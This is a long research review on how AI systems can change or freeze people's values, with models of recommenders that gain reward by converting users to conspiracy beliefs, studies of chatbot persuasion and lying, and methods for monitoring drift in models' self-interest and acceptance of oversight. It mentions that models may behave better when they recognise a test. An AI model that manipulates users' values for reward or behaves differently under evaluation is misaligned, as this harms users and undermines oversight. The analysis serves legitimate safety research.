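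The new version also plays down curiosity and love of humanity, which used to have their own sections. OpenAI presents the cuts as the removal of style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The label matters because people will scrutinize a change in values more closely than a change in tone, and OpenAI chose the label for its own change.

Neither Newsroom America nor Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions a public consultation before the revision. Constantin reports that OpenAI is now asking people where they disagree with the new balance between the values. Their answers may shape the next version, but not this one. The revision mainly reflects what OpenAI has learned about its models and is not evidence that the public's values have changed.

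#### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic uses a document called a constitution to train its Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 22, 2026) announced a thorough rewrite. The earlier constitution listed separate principles, whereas the new one explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. Future revisions are easier to judge when the document gives reasons rather than bare rules, because critics can check whether the reasons still hold.

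Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude and says all other guidance and training should agree with it. Many people inside and outside Anthropic contributed to the document, but contributing to a text doesn't give someone the power to approve or reject it, and the vision remains Anthropic's.

Several Claude models also contributed to the constitution. Consulting them is a sensible way to find passages that a model might misread, especially since the document is written mainly for Claude. But those models had already learned values from Anthropic's earlier training, so consulting them gives the company's older choices some influence over its new ones. A model's approval also adds little to a revision's legitimacy, because Anthropic trained the model.

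## When a system shapes the values it is meant to follow

If a system has changed what people value, their approval of it can count for as little as a model's approval of its own constitution. Suppose the transplant centre's advisory program favours patients who would gain the most years of life, and Maria, who reads its advice every day, gradually comes to agree. When the centre next collects her judgements, they match the program's advice almost perfectly. The centre may conclude that the program follows her values well, even though she partly learned those values from it.

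Her new view may still be right, because the program may have pointed out something she had overlooked. But her agreement is no longer independent evidence that the view is right. If the centre always updates the program to match her latest view, the program helps to set the standard by which the centre judges it. The danger is greater if training rewards the program whenever she agrees, because the program can then earn the reward by changing her mind.

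### Rewards for changing people

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express this problem mathematically. Researchers usually model a trained system as a Markov decision process, in which the system observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward that depends on the result. The reward function represents what the person wants, and it never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let it change:

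$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad \text{reward} = R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The first expression means that the system's actions affect the person as well as the rest of the world. The second means that the reward depends on which version of the person is judging, and the mathematics doesn't determine which version that should be.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a recommender can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates seeing one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the next one at +100. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his original views. Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. The first conspiracy theory lowers the total by 100, the second brings it back to zero, and the third makes it positive. A system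 that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob and keep him converted, although nobody designed it to spread conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximize clicks over time have much the same incentive.

The example also works with smaller numbers. If each later conspiracy theory earned 1 point instead of 100, converting Bob would still lead to a higher total score after about 100 more of them. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases where influence is irreversible, a system that plans far enough ahead will influence people whenever their average ratings would be higher afterwards.

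Shortening the horizon only partly solves the problem. A recommender that looks one step ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, but it may show him clickbait, which gets a click now and loses his trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The designers could instead keep using the values Bob had when they first asked him. This would protect him if they asked before he saw any conspiracy theories. If they asked afterwards, the system would keep him a conspiracy theorist, and if he recovered, it would convert him again. Asking him regularly might not help, because once converted, Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

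Serving someone's original values can even change those values. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it was his original ambition.

### Unwanted influence or excessive caution

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement the system should maximize. All of them fail in at least some cases:

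| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores what the person wanted before the system influenced them |
| The person's at the start | Can hold people to old values, or make them miserable for the sake of those values |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their values, and still allows some unwanted influence |
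| The person's at each moment, provided the system does not change how the person develops | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
| The person's about the next step only | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| That of one version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and serving that version can still change the person |
| That of every possible version of the person | Often leaves the system nothing to do |

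Training a chatbot on ratings of its answers, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-4o, resembles the second rule because people rate an answer after reading it, and by then the answer may have flattered or misled them.

The last rule is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits a policy $\pi$ (a way of choosing actions) only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction:

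$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

$EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that version $\theta$ of the person would expect from the policy. The rule allows influence that everyone involved would welcome. But Bob's original self objects to every conspiracy theory, so in his case the rule allows only inaction.

Designers can therefore either limit a system to help that no version of the person would object to, which may leave it little to do, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. Inaction is a poor choice for a tutor or a therapist, whose job is to change people. Suppose a tutor makes a pupil practise mathematics. The pupil rates the first lesson at −100, comes to love the subject and rates every later lesson at +100. These are the same numbers as in Bob's case, but most people would approve of the tutor. Carroll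 and colleagues likewise point out that a different story can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics.

The tutor and the recommender may differ in how they change people's minds. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If Maria changed her mind because the program showed her sound evidence about former drinkers, the change would be justified under van de Poel's test, regardless of who supplied the evidence.

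*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is an experimental counterpart to Bob's case. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. When allowed to lie, the model could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants also trusted AI more, and found the model more informative, when it had argued for the conspiracy. A company that trained a chatbot on such ratings would be rewarding it for arguing for conspiracy theories.

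However, these participants were not trapped as Bob was, because later corrections reversed the effect. Telling the models to give only accurate information also made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. Such a rule is a practical compromise between inaction and unrestricted influence, but it doesn't prevent all unwanted influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily, and it learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, which it could do without telling her anything false.

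Later work extends the problem from individuals to societies. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for when using a system changes the values by which people judge it. For example, people who deal with AI systems all the time may gradually accept the systems acting more independently. A developer that then surveyed the public would find support for giving its systems more independence. An observer could at least compare Bob with people who do not use the recommender, but such a comparison becomes harder when nearly everyone uses similar systems.

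Carroll and colleagues also simplify the problem by assuming that designers know how people's values change. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which values are hidden and the system observes them only indirectly. Such a system may be unable to tell whether someone's new choices result from its own influence, other experiences or noise.

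### How an assistant can hold people back

An assistant can also keep people from revising their values without earning any reward for it. This would be a form of value lock-in, in which AI systems hold people or societies to values they would otherwise have revised. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen.

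In the model, $V$ is what a user values, $M$ is the assistant's estimate of $V$, and $E$ represents the environment, or more exactly the values that would suit the user best in current conditions. The full model uses a list of numbers for each, but the simplest case needs only one. Suppose $E$ is the best balance between privacy and convenience, and new technology shifts it steadily at speed $v$. The user and the assistant then change as follows:

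$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = \lambda(V - M)$$

The learning weight $w$ measures how strongly experience draws the user towards $E$, and the learning rate $\lambda$ measures how quickly the assistant updates its estimate of the user. The alignment strength $\alpha$ measures how strongly the assistant draws the user towards that estimate. The term "alignment strength" is misleading, because an assistant could carry out a user's wishes perfectly without influencing the user. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their use of it may be unusual.

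Eventually $V$ and $M$ move at the same speed as $E$, each a fixed distance behind. Setting the assistant's speed equal to $v$ gives

$$\lambda(V - M) = v, \quad \text{so} \quad V - M = \frac{v}{\lambda}$$

Doing the same for the user, and substituting this result, gives

$$v = -\frac{\alpha v}{\lambda} + w(E - V), \quad \text{so} \quad E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

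With $v = 0.01$ and $w = 0.1$, a user not influenced by an assistant lags the environment by 0.1, because learning from experience takes time. When an assistant does influence the user, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.02$, the user lags by 1.1, eleven times as much, and the assistant lags the user by another 0.5.

These results match the paper's solution, which gives the user's lag as $v(\alpha + \lambda)/(\lambda w)$ and the assistant's as $v(\alpha + \lambda + w)/(\lambda w)$. With the same numbers, these formulas give 1.1 and 1.6. But the example is extreme, with $\alpha$ ten times as large as $\lambda$. The paper's default settings make them equal, which only doubles the user's lag.

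The distance between the user and the assistant does not depend on $\alpha$. A user therefore cannot tell from their disagreements how much the assistant is holding them back. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant less as it diverges from their values:

$$P(\text{use}) = e^{-\gamma (V - M)^2}$$

This formula does not contain $E$, so people may keep relying on an assistant that agrees with them while both fall further behind. The paper calls this a trust trap.

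The basic model probably overstates the trap, because it keeps the assistant's pull constant however little people use it. With the paper's default sensitivity, $\gamma = 5$, the user in the example would rely on the assistant only about 29% of the time. If the pull weakened in proportion, the lag would fall from 1.1 to about 0.39. Sycophancy could reverse most of this reduction. If flattery made users 90% less sensitive to the disagreement, they would rely on the assistant 88% of the time and the lag would return to about 0.98.

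Tomašev and colleagues also prove that, in this steadily changing environment, any increase in $\alpha$ leaves the user and assistant worse off overall. The assistant in the model can only pull its user towards the past, so having no influence is bound to be best.

### Sudden changes

To study sudden changes, such as a technological breakthrough or an ecological crisis, the researchers moved $E$ abruptly and counted the steps until people regained 90% of their earlier utility (a measure of how well their values fit the environment). Recovery took longer as $\alpha$ increased. It became much slower when a strong pull ($\alpha$ above 0.25) was combined with slow updating ($\lambda$ below 0.1), which left the estimate outdated. Faster updating greatly reduced the delay.

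In the simple equations, a user whom no assistant influences closes 90% of the gap in about 23 steps after a single jump in $E$. When an assistant does influence the user, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.02$, this takes about 300 steps. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.2 reduces the time to about 50 steps.

In a further simulation with a very large jump, a population with $\alpha = 0.1$ recovered quickly, while one with $\alpha = 0.5$ remained far from the new $E$. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second population as trapped, but the simulation ended only 120 steps after the jump. They also prove that the effects of any single disturbance in the basic model eventually die out, so a permanent gap requires an environment that keeps moving. Still, a delay of several decades would matter to the people living through it.

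### Groups and institutions

The main simulations followed 1,000 users, each with an assistant. Users shared some values with everyone and others only with their own group. Friends also influenced each other. When everyone faces the same conditions, their influence does not shorten the average lag, because friends are just as far behind. When groups face different conditions, strong social ties can draw them all towards the average. For example, two groups whose best values are +1 and −1 may both end up near 0, which suits neither.

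AI does not cause this convergence in the basic model. Once conditions stop changing, each assistant catches up with its user and has no further effect. The result is different if developers train all assistants towards the same fixed values, as Anthropic does with its constitution. Suppose those values lie at 0 and the two groups have no contact with each other. The first group then settles at

$$V_1 = \frac{w}{w + \alpha\,\dfrac{c}{\lambda + c}}$$

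where $c$ measures how strongly the developer's values shape the assistant. With the paper's default settings and $c = 0.1$, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5, so the assistants have halved the difference between them. This would be a loss if the groups differed in how they care for elderly relatives, but a gain if one of them approved of domestic violence.

Lock-in can also slow a society's institutions. Tomašev and colleagues consider the case in which $E$ depends partly on what people already value, as when laws follow public opinion. If outside forces would move $E$ at speed $v$ and institutions respond to the public at rate $r$, the actual speed of change is

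$$\frac{v}{1 + \dfrac{r}{w}\left(1 + \dfrac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

With $r = 0.05$ and $w = 0.1$, society changes at two thirds of speed $v$ without AI influence, but at only 15% of $v$ when $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.02$. People would not seem far out of step with their institutions, because both would have slowed down.

### Reducing the pull when people need to adapt

Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, in which the assistant's pull weakens when its user has fallen behind and returns to normal once the user has caught up:

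$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = -\eta\,\alpha\,(V - E)^2 + \kappa(\alpha_{\text{target}} - \alpha)$$

Here $\eta$ sets how quickly the pull weakens and $\kappa$ sets how quickly it returns to its target. In simulations of a sudden change, users adapted much faster than with a constant $\alpha$ of 0.8. But if the assistant kept updating its estimate slowly, the estimate still reflected the old values when the pull returned, and the assistant drew the user back toward them. Increasing $\lambda$ during the change largely solved this. The researchers warn that fast updating could make real assistants swing back and forth.

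Fast updating prevents an assistant from holding people to their old values, but it also makes the assistant accept new values that it helped to produce, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues identified. Tomašev and colleagues' model leaves out this risk because its assistant gains nothing by changing its user. A company that trains an assistant on its users' satisfaction faces this risk, so before increasing $\lambda$ it would have to examine how people's values changed.

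A more basic difficulty is that the formula requires the assistant to know $E$. A developer would have to measure what its users ought to value, not just what they do value. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals but do not say which ones would work.

### Whether newer values are better

The model treats $E$ as the best set of values for current conditions, meaning that people who hold them are happier or coordinate better with others. This is a poor measure of moral progress. A person who opposed slavery in a society that depended on it would have been far from $E$ and would probably have suffered for it. If a society turned against a minority, an assistant that held its users to their earlier views would protect people. Adaptive alignment would remove this protection, because it weakens the assistant's pull on anyone who has not followed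 the change.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish beneficial changes from harmful ones such as the erosion of human rights. They also note that resisting social change may sometimes be morally necessary. The model therefore shows how assistants might slow value change, but not whether this would be bad. Judging that requires van de Poel's distinction between progress and regress.

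### Whether assistants pull people towards their past

Evidence is mixed on whether chatbots strengthen people's existing views. Smithsonian Magazine describes an experiment in which American voters spent about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Those whose chatbot supported their own candidate became more committed. But Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved more than two points towards him.

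*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports, by contrast, that a chatbot told to strengthen participants' views on issues such as housing and immigration did not strengthen them. When researchers told it to weaken those views, participants became less confident in them for up to 21 days. If everyday assistants have similar effects, they may weaken existing views more than they preserve them.

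Neither experiment tests the model's assumption directly. An outdated assistant would draw people back to views they had already begun to abandon, which differs from strengthening views they still hold. To test the assumption, researchers would need to follow people whose values were changing and compare those whose assistants retained their old views with those whose assistants did not.

Assistants may also help people learn, for example by explaining a new technology or an unfamiliar moral argument, but the model uses the same $w$ for people with and without an assistant. An assistant that doubled $w$ would reduce its user's lag whenever $\alpha$ was smaller than $\lambda$, even though it still pulled the user somewhat towards the past.

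### How strongly chatbots influence people

AI systems can be very persuasive when people engage with them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems did better than world championship debaters, even when the debaters could choose their issues, prepare in advance and earn £1,000 bonuses. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Their advantage came mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly, since coached human experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and length. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models persuade people more than standard campaign advertisements do.

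Everyday use seems to have a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second and third used an ordinary chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

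The covert chatbot may have been so ineffective because it had to wait for its subject to come up, while the single conversation kept people's attention on one subject. Secrecy probably does not explain the difference. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them and showing them its instructions reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested, so openness should have made the single conversation less persuasive.

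Tadepalli (2026) also stresses the importance of attention in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. During the 2026 American midterm elections, one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. This low reply rate is weaker evidence about personal assistants, because people choose to talk to them. The covert-persuasion experiment is more relevant, since its participants used the chatbot for weeks and still barely changed their minds.

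Even so, that experiment does not directly measure $\alpha$. It tested opinions about one policy, which may change more or less easily than a value such as fairness. The chatbot also argued against people's views instead of drawing them back to earlier ones. The comparison group used a chatbot too, so any influence the two chatbots shared would not have shown up. If the covert effect built up at the same rate for a year, it would reach about 0.22 standard deviations, but it could just as well fade. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the effects of a single conversation with a chatbot did not last.

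If $\alpha$ is small, lock-in of the kind in the model is less likely. The extra lag that an assistant causes is the distance between user and assistant multiplied by $\alpha/w$:

$$\frac{v}{w}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\lambda} = \frac{\alpha}{w}\,(V - M)$$

In the earlier example, the assistant's pull was twice as strong as learning from experience, so a distance of 0.5 caused an extra lag of 1. If the pull were a tenth as strong as learning, the same extra lag would require a distance of 10. Most people would stop using an assistant long before it became that outdated.

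But an assistant could hold people back without persuading them of anything. Tomašev and colleagues also consider assistants that select the information their users receive. Suppose a fraction $\phi$ of what a user learns about the world reflects the assistant's old estimate of the user's values instead of current conditions. Even with $\alpha = 0$, the lag becomes

$$E - V = \frac{v}{w(1 - \phi)}\left(1 + \frac{\phi w}{\lambda}\right)$$

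With $\phi = 0.5$ and the other parameters at their earlier values, the lag rises from 0.1 to 0.7. A news assistant might cause this increase by leaving out stories about a moral problem because its user showed no interest in them years ago. Experiments in which a chatbot argues with people do not measure this effect, because the assistant can produce it without arguing, just by leaving out what might have changed the user's mind.

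## How to tell whether a system still serves its values

A news assistant that leaves out stories about a moral problem may still get excellent ratings, because its users do not know what they are missing. An operator that monitored only satisfaction would never notice the harm. Nobody can measure a value such as fairness directly, so an operator has to count something else and hope that the count changes when the system harms the value.

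### From a value to a response

In value-sensitive design, designers turn a value into norms, which state what people should do or avoid, and then turn the norms into design requirements. Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate this with a German app that collected health data during the COVID-19 pandemic. They translate the avoidance of harm into norms about privacy and fairness, and those into technical requirements. Monitoring begins in the same way but ends with a measurement and an action. The imaginary tax office, which wants its self-learning fraud detector to treat people fairly, might make these choices:

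| Step | The tax office's choice | What the choice leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Fairness | Other values, such as privacy |
| Norm | Officials should rarely investigate honest people | Other parts of fairness, such as giving people reasons for a decision |
| Indicator (what the office counts) | Share of honest declarants whom the detector flags | How long investigations last and how officials treat people |
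| Threshold (the level at which it acts) | 7%, compared with 5% at release | Harm to the people wrongly flagged while the rate is below 7% |
| Response | Stop using the detector until staff find the cause | Compensation for people already harmed |

Deriving a norm from a value can go wrong in many ways, because people can derive opposite norms from the same value. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a polluting factory. Two people who both care about the good of the community may disagree about it, one defending it because it brings jobs and the other opposing it because it pollutes. An indicator that counts only jobs or only pollution favors one side. Tzeng and Dignum add that a concrete version of a value may become outdated. For example, a carmaker that measured safety by injuries to drivers and passengers would have missed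 the growing concern for pedestrians.

Setting the threshold is a moral decision. If 95,000 honest people file returns, a threshold of 7% allows almost 6,650 unnecessary investigations a year. Statisticians can tell the office how reliably it could detect a given rate, but not how many unnecessary investigations are acceptable.

An indicator can also stay level while the system harms the value. Suppose a tenth of honest declarants belong to a minority, and at release the detector wrongly flags 5% of both the minority and everyone else. A year later it flags 14% of the minority and 4% of everyone else. The overall rate is still 5%, but honest members of the minority are now three and a half times as likely as others to face an investigation. A separate indicator for the minority would reveal this, but the office can only create one for a group it has thought of.

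OpenAI says that before it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the model did well in routine tests and the users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had no measurement to weigh against the good results, and it released the model.

### How many cases the tax office needs

Suppose the tax office wants to detect a rise from 5% to 7% in the share of honest declarants whom the detector flags. The share will differ a little between any two samples, even if the detector has not changed. The office therefore has to decide how often it will tolerate being wrong. A common choice is a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it is real (the power). The number of honest declarants it must examine in each of two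 periods is then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is 0.05 and $p_2$ is 0.07. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. The result is about 2,210 honest declarants per period. Detecting a rise to only 6% would take about 8,150.

The office has to find these people by investigating every return in a random sample. It can then calculate what share of the honest declarants the detector had flagged. Its ordinary investigations are not enough, because if it investigates only flagged returns, it cannot learn how many honest declarants the detector did not flag. If 95% of declarants are honest, the office needs about 2,330 random investigations to find 2,210 honest cases.

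The office could avoid these investigations by assuming that every unflagged return is honest. This works fairly well where fraud is rare, but where fraud is common it underestimates how often the detector flags honest returns. Suppose that in one trade 400 of 1,000 returns are fraudulent, and the detector flags 240 of them along with 42 of the 600 honest ones. It has wrongly flagged 7% of the honest returns. If the office counted all 718 unflagged returns as honest, it would divide 42 by 760 (718 + 42) and get 5.5%.

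Watching the share of flagged returns that turn out to be fraudulent would be even more misleading. Suppose the office receives 100,000 returns a year, the share that are fraudulent rises from 5% to 7%, and the detector catches 60% of the fraudulent returns in both years. If the detector flags 5% of honest people in the first year and 7% in the second, about 39% of flagged returns are fraudulent in both years. The detector seems equally accurate in both years, but it flags 1,760 more honest people in the second.

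Random investigations also raise a moral problem, because they burden people whom nobody suspects. The required sample hardly depends on the number of taxpayers, so this problem matters most in small systems. If the share of 95,000 honest declarants who are investigated rises from 5% to 7%, there are 1,900 more unnecessary investigations a year. One round of random checks would burden about 2,100 honest people whom the detector had not flagged. In a country a hundred times larger, the same number of checks could expose a fault that affected 190,000 people.

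Frequent testing creates another problem. If the office runs twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level and the detector never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

After a few false alarms, staff may stop taking alarms seriously. The office could lower the risk of a false alarm to about 0.4% per test, and so to 5% for the whole year, but it would need about 3,870 honest cases a month. It could instead repeat each test that raises an alarm, using fresh samples, and act only if the second test agrees. This reduces the yearly risk to about 3%, but a real rise to 7% would trigger both alarms only 64% of the time. If the rise persisted, the office would have another chance to detect it the next month.

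Small groups are the hardest to protect in this way. If the random checks include only 300 honest members of a minority in each period, the office has about an 18% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7% among them. The chance would reach 80% only if the rate rose to about 11%. A report of "no significant change" should therefore give the minority little reassurance. The office could investigate more members of the minority at random, but this would place an extra burden on the people it wants to protect. It could instead combine the results of several periods, but it would then detect a rise later.

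Both remedies require the office to know who belongs to the minority. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that auditors without this information cannot tell whether a system affects groups differently. A tax office that keeps ethnicity out of its detector may therefore still need to collect it, store it separately and let only the auditors use it.

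### An instrument for language models

A language model's behaviour also varies by chance, since it may answer the same question differently each time. In October 2026, Kaplan built an instrument that takes this into account. It compares a model's answers to the same prompts before and after a change. Thirty questions test whether the model seeks more resources or access than its task requires, and 30 more test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions has six wordings. Another 35 prompts are harmful requests that the model should refuse. A second language model classifies the answers, and the drift is the change in the percentage of acceptable ones.

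To measure how often the instrument gives false alarms, Kaplan asked each version of a model every question twice and compared the two sets of answers. Any significant difference had to be a false alarm, because the model had not changed. Significant differences appeared in 2 of 40 comparisons for self-interest, 1 of 40 for accepting oversight and none of 40 for harmful requests, which is about what one would expect at the 5% level.

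To produce drift of known strength, Kaplan then trained two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on sets of 6,000 medical answers in which a fixed share was subtly harmful. The instrument detected the resulting drift, but its precision varied. The smallest change in self-interest that it would detect 80% of the time was about 3 percentage points when Qwen reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points when Qwen did not reason or when Llama answered. For harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points, so a ten-point fall in refusals could easily go unnoticed.

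Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and little from the classifier, so asking more questions would improve the instrument more than using a better classifier would. Rewording the same questions would help less than adding new ones, because a model tends to answer different wordings alike. The classifier does not have to be more capable than the model it judges, because mistakes it makes both before and after the change largely cancel out.

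In two of Kaplan's other results, an indicator stayed level while behaviour got worse. In a preliminary run, the average over seven kinds of behaviour barely moved, although acceptable answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points. In the main experiments, a version of Qwen trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice seemed unaffected when it reasoned before answering, but acceptable answers on self-interest fell by 30 points when reasoning was switched off. A company that tested the model with reasoning on, and later switched reasoning off to save money, would expose its users to drift that its test had missed.

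It is also possible to mistake a harmless change in an indicator for a harmful one. Kaplan also measured internal model activity that earlier researchers had associated with power-seeking. In Qwen, training on entirely correct medical advice changed this measure about twice as much as subsequent training on the harmful content did, but the correct advice did not make the model behave worse.

Kaplan tested only small open models that had been made to drift on purpose, so the error rates may differ for a commercial chatbot. All such measurements are less reliable when a model can recognize a test, because it may behave better in the test than in ordinary use.

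### Auditing

Outsiders will believe measurements only if they have reason to trust whoever made them. Mökander and colleagues propose ethics-based auditing, in which an auditor uses a structured procedure to check whether a system or organisation behaves consistently with stated principles or norms. The auditor may work for the same organisation but must be independent of the managers who run the system. An audit of the tax detector would combine asking why the office uses the detector and how it reaches its decisions, reading the code, and measuring the detector's effects on taxpayers.

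The proposal fits van de Poel's argument closely. Mökander and colleagues set seven criteria for a good audit, including that it should be continuous and that its findings should feed into redesign. They also want the auditor to treat the system as part of its social setting, keep a record that others can follow, connect misconduct to sanctions, take account of the company's incentives, and work constructively with the people who run the system. This last criterion could make auditors too lenient. Mökander and colleagues suggest that when a system fails, both its owner and its auditor should lose their licences.

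An audit checks a system against whatever principles the organisation has adopted, without settling whether they are right, so a company with undemanding principles can pass. Even demanding principles may conflict, as the two standards of fairness did in Amsterdam. Mökander and colleagues think that an audit can at least force an organisation to state and defend its choices publicly. They also warn that companies may cheat, as Volkswagen did when it installed software that manipulated its cars' exhaust gases during emissions tests.

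There is little evidence on how such audits work in practice. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi observed the drug company AstraZeneca for twelve months as it prepared for and underwent one. The main difficulties were familiar from other kinds of corporate governance, and better indicators would not have solved them. They included deciding what the audit should cover and getting separate parts of a large company to apply the same standards.

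#### Continuous auditing

An annual audit can miss changes in a system that updates every few hours. *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) adapts a method that accountants have discussed since the 1980s, in which software checks transactions almost as soon as they happen and reports exceptions to an auditor. For AI, the software would continuously compare a system's behaviour with norms and standards. Minkkinen and colleagues leave principles out of their definition of continuous auditing because software cannot check a principle until somebody has turned it into a norm. Continuous auditing therefore cannot detect violations of a principle that the chosen norms and indicators do not cover.

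In 2022, Minkkinen and colleagues assessed nearly 40 tools and frameworks and rated fewer than a quarter as highly suitable for continuous auditing. Few repeated their checks regularly. Newer tools may do better, but more frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If a company tested a new version of its model every five hours, the length of Cursor's training cycle, one test per version at the 5% significance level would produce about 88 false alarms a year.

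Someone also has to audit the auditing software, and if another program does it, that program needs auditing too. Minkkinen and colleagues recommend keeping the software simple and transparent enough for people to check it themselves. This is a good reason to prefer a plain count of wrongly flagged taxpayers to a second neural network that judges whether the first is fair.

#### Access for outsiders

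Because continuous auditing needs constant access to a system, Minkkinen and colleagues expected it to suit a company's internal auditors best. Some outsiders have since gained similar access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

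People with such access could answer questions that outside researchers have been unable to answer, such as whether OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT-5 between August and October 2025 or only changed its instructions. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but those examiners have legal powers, while METR works at Anthropic by agreement. All four organisations specialize in the behaviour and inner workings of advanced models, and none is known mainly for work on fairness or privacy, so their presence does not guarantee that anyone is monitoring those values.

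### What the law requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Providers must also have a written plan for this monitoring. Minkkinen and colleagues noted that the draft Act left the practical details of monitoring largely open, so providers have considerable freedom to choose indicators.

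The duty will have little practical effect until the end of 2027. In July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. For systems with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover has until 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but a provider cannot check whether a system still meets requirements that do not yet apply, so for Annex III systems the duty effectively starts on 2 December 2027 too.

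Besides safety and performance, the Act covers fundamental rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination. Providers must manage risks to these rights and report serious incidents in which a system leads to a breach of laws protecting them. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, as they could in the tax office. The Omnibus may make bias easier to measure because, according to Orrick, it gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

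However, the Act protects a list of values that legislators have already recognized. It does not require providers to find out whether people's values or their understanding of fairness have changed. It also covers only certain uses. A model that a public authority uses to assess eligibility for welfare benefits would generally count as high-risk, but the imaginary tax detector might not, because under the Act's preamble, systems used by tax authorities in administrative proceedings should not count as law-enforcement systems.

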